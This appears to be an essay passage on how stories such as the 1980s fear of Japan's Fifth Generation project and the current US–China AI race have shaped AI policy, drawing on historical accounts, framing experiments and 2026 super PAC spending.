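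Congress needed little persuading. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior aide to the House Armed Services Committee, complained to Cooper that the administration seemed indifferent to the Japanese, and recommended giving DARPA much more than the $50 million it wanted for the first year. President Reagan signed the funding into law that December.

Roland and Shiman think that Japan's project alarmed many in Congress more than the Soviet Union did. But Reagan was already increasing defence spending, and influential members had responded warmly when Cooper first raised the idea with them. The story probably made it easier to get money for a plan that its sponsors already wanted, and perhaps increased the amount.

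Selling the plan also changed it. Kahn wanted to build up research and see where it led, but Cooper knew that Congress would want products. DARPA therefore promised a robot vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help manage naval battles. The vehicle was supposed to cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour. The planners thought this would need software that applied about 7,000 rules a second, while existing systems managed 50 to 100.

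In 1985, a conference participant told colleagues that DARPA's programme was a success because "We've got the money." By 1993 DARPA had spent almost exactly $1 billion without achieving machine intelligence, and it never delivered the promised vehicle or pilot's assistant. But the navy used parts of the battle system, speech recognition improved a good deal, and DARPA helped to make computers with many processors practical. A planning tool from the programme's last years helped the army move a corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf in 1990. As hopes for thinking machines faded, DARPA's managers renamed their goal "high performance computing" and carried on with much the same methods.

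Opponents told a story about danger, in which the programme would lead to killer robots and faulty software controlling missiles could start a nuclear war. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group formed in the early 1980s, gave these warnings. The objections were serious, but according to Roland and Shiman they only improved the programme's standing in the Pentagon.

Three other large programmes began in the same few years, and Garvey attributes all of them to the same alarm.

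| Programme | Money | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan | $500 million over ten years | Computers that reason and handle ordinary Japanese | Working prototypes and free software, but few users |
| Strategic Computing, US | $1 billion over ten years | Machine intelligence with military uses | Faster computers and better speech recognition, but no machine intelligence |
| MCC, US companies | Nearly $70 million a year by 1985 | Shared long-term research | Wound down from 2000 |
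| Alvey, Britain | $500 million | Joint research by companies and universities | More collaboration, but no revival of the British industry |
| ESPRIT, Europe | $1.5 billion over five years | Joint research across borders | Continued in later phases until 1998 |

MCC, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, was a private consortium that grew from 13 companies to 21. Congress helped it in 1984 by limiting the antitrust penalties that companies risked for doing joint research. ESPRIT was partly a reaction to the size of the American programme, so by then governments were responding to each other as well as to Japan.

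The main mistake in the story was treating a research project as a plan for economic conquest. Japan's economy stagnated in the 1990s, and the American lead in AI and software grew. Roland and Shiman hesitate to credit Strategic Computing with this, because American companies did so much of the work and the Japanese had chosen an unpromising approach before anyone in Washington reacted. Garvey adds that Americans who called the Japanese project a failure did not hold their own programmes to the same standard.

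### A race with China

The American story about China also started with a published plan. In 2017 China's State Council said it wanted the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American companies used this plan. That year the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS sponsored an article in *The Atlantic* comparing the contest to the space race. In 2018 Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind China. Two years earlier, when he went jogging around Tiananmen Square, Facebook was still courting the Chinese government.

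The defence suppliers Palantir and Scale AI used the same argument to lobby for more military AI, and both won large contracts. Their executives may have been sincere, since someone who feared China might well start a defence company. Sam Altman's sincerity is easier to doubt. In 2015 he proposed his own "Manhattan Project for AI". By 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, he was warning people in the American intelligence agencies about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asking for billions of dollars of public money so that OpenAI could keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch.

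The race story has since been used to support opposite policies. Officials in the Biden administration feared that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage, so in October 2022 they restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Several of these officials came from a small group of research organisations that worried about catastrophic risks. Trump's advisers mostly doubted that AGI was near, and wanted the rest of the world to depend on American technology. David Sacks argued that Chinese AI running on American chips was better than China building its own. Nvidia, which makes the chips, agreed with him, while Anthropic wanted tighter controls. Opponents of California's safety bill, SB 1047, also cited the race, warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

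Transformer has ties to one side of this dispute, because its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded two of the organisations that influenced Biden's policy. But the article discloses this and criticises that network along with the others.

It also makes a good case that the race is partly imaginary. China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy does not mention AGI, and its government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project. But Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot do compete with American ones. Garvey, who thinks the Japanese threat was empty, wrote in 2018 that the Chinese one might have some substance. His *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race* (2020) draws lessons from the Japanese case for the contest with China.

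The story of an AI race may also make safety harder to achieve in China. A Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai complained that Trump's AI Action Plan, which begins by announcing a race for global dominance, had weakened the position of people in China who wanted guardrails. This is only one person's account, but a story could plausibly affect policy this way without persuading anyone in the United States.

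### Can governments believe in both the race and the danger?

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet policy, argues in an essay for the Internet Governance Project (2026) that two stories have driven AI policy for four years. One is that AI could escape human control, which is a reason to slow down and cooperate with other countries. The other is that America is in a race, which is a reason to speed up and handicap China. He thinks the two policies contradict each other, and that many companies and officials want both.

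Mueller's main evidence comes from the summer of 2026. On 2 June Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order stated that this was not a licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed the export rule that led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone. The department lifted the rule on 30 June. In late July 1,324 employees of AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to control the speed of automated AI development. Mueller points out that such an effort would need China, which Anthropic wants to deprive of advanced chips.

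The contradiction Mueller criticizes is real but not complete. Someone could want to slow China down so that American developers have time to be careful, which is roughly Aschenbrenner's argument for using some of a lead to work on safety. Countries have also negotiated arms limits with rivals while denying them technology. Mueller's criticism works best against people who cite AI's danger to justify restricting China, then cite the race with China to oppose restrictions on themselves. He prefers a third story, in which AI is one part of a global digital market, and that story suits his preference for light regulation.

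### What experiments have found

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested the race story on 2,000 American adults in 2018. Everyone read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read a short article arguing that America must stay ahead, others one about the risk of a catastrophic war, and a third group an appeal to common humanity. The researchers asked everyone whether the country should invest more in military AI and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China.

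On average, people weakly agreed with both. The two answers were almost unrelated, so most respondents evidently did not see the contradiction that worries Mueller. The articles made little difference, except that the one about the risk of war cut agreement with more military investment by 27 per cent. The call to stay ahead may have had little effect because even the comparison group had read about an arms race. The experiment therefore cannot show how people would answer if they had never heard of one.

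In three experiments, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about present harms. The danger story can therefore change opinion, but the experiments did not measure how long the effect lasts.

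In the best-known study of metaphors in policy, Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave nearly 1,500 students a report on a city's rising crime. About three-quarters of the students whose report called crime a "beast" proposed tougher enforcement, compared with 56 per cent of those whose report called it a "virus", who were more likely to propose social reform. Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers later ran four experiments and found no such effect. Calling AI a new Manhattan Project or a new electricity grid may therefore not change many minds by itself.

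Political scientists test whole stories with the Narrative Policy Framework, which divides a policy story into a setting, characters, a plot and a moral. Michael Jones used it to test stories about climate change on well over a thousand Americans, giving them versions with similar facts but different heroes and villains. The more readers liked the hero, the more they accepted the story's view of the risk and its preferred policy. This fits the startup story, which depends on a likeable founder. But Jones could not control which heroes readers liked, and they may have liked heroes who shared the views they already held.

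Legislators have more influence than the public over most AI laws, and one large experiment tested how they respond to stories. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislators about AI policy. Compared with basic information about the think tank, a story about an AI issue raised engagement with the material by about 30 per cent, at least as much as expert information did. Stories can get legislators' attention, but the researchers measured interest in policy resources, not votes, so the study doesn't show whether stories change policy.

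None of these experiments compared the garage story with the Manhattan Project story, and most exposed people to one message at a time. In real debates, people hear at least two sides. Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that when people hear competing arguments, an argument's quality matters more than how often they hear it.

### What the AI industry's money bought

The rival explanation is that interests come first and stories follow. The simplest test is to see where the money went. Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC (a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections), started in August 2025 and wants one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* lists its main donors as Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million together.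 Leading the Future copied the methods of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC.

A smaller network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million, and that the company gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money did not go to elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts total gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to such groups at more than $180 million. The centre wants stricter limits on political money, but both networks have been open about wanting to influence AI policy.

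The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Bores still lost the Democratic primary in June. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) warns against reading the result as a victory for the industry's money or as a sign that candidates would now avoid the subject.

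In the autumn, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a close race was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports nine losses in the first twelve competitive races called, but that count combines AI money with the much larger sums from cryptocurrency.

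The networks can advertise high success rates because they support so many candidates who would have won anyway. White (2026) illustrates this in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* with figures for Fairshake, which won all 74 races in which its candidate was a favourite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. The high rate is meant to frighten legislators into not offending the industry. If this works, the money influences policy without changing many votes in elections.

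The results are poor evidence about which AI policy voters prefer. Fortune found that most of the Republicans backed by either network in the closest races had lost, so party probably mattered more than AI there. The results do show that the industry's money could not reliably get its donors the outcome they wanted. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that by October Altman had said AI money in politics was clearly not working, and Brockman had told OpenAI's staff that he did not plan to give a second $25 million. He called it "so much of a distraction".

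Attempts to limit state AI laws had already failed twice in Congress in 2025 because members of both parties opposed them, according to NOTUS, a Washington news site. Supporters had the startup story, the race story and most of the industry's lobbyists. Perhaps the opponents had a better story, about states protecting children and workers. But state officials also had an interest in keeping their powers, so a determined defender of the interests-first view could explain these defeats too.

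The interests-first view explains Nvidia and Facebook well, but if its supporters can find a matching interest after every vote, no vote could count against it. It can be tested only if someone names the interest in advance. The 2022 export controls are its hardest case, because officials persuaded by a story about AGI imposed a cost on one of the country's most valuable companies. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* are another hard case, since many of them own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable.

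### How to tell a reason from an excuse

Dated private documents would be the best evidence of whether a story changed a policy or only justified it. Kahn's drafts show that DARPA kept the same plan while changing the enemy it cited, which the speeches to Congress would not have revealed. The lawsuit between Musk and Altman made public a similar record, the emails of OpenAI's founders. Nobody outside government yet has comparable papers on the chip controls. If officials were looking for ways to restrict trade with China before they heard about AGI, the AGI story was an excuse.

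Researchers could also extend the experiment on state legislators by sending randomly chosen legislators a startup story, a Manhattan Project story or plain facts about the same bill, then recording who sponsored it and how each legislator voted. They would need to compare legislators who had received similar amounts from AI donors. A large difference between the groups would show that stories matter even when donations are similar. One email would probably have a small effect, though, so finding no difference would not prove that years of repetition have no effect.

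Another useful sign is what people do when their interests change. Anthropic sells no chips, so it loses little by supporting chip controls. Its belief in the danger of a Chinese lead would be more credible if it kept supporting a control that hurt its own sales. Facebook failed a similar test between 2016 and 2018.

Seeing whether a policy outlasts the threat used to justify it is just as informative. Strategic Computing outlived the fear of Japanese AI, which suggests that the fear was not the main reason for it. Transformer reported in 2026 that the American and Chinese governments were considering official talks on AI. If the talks produced limits that both sides kept, the companies that now cite China as their reason for opposing safety laws would have to accept those laws or find another reason.
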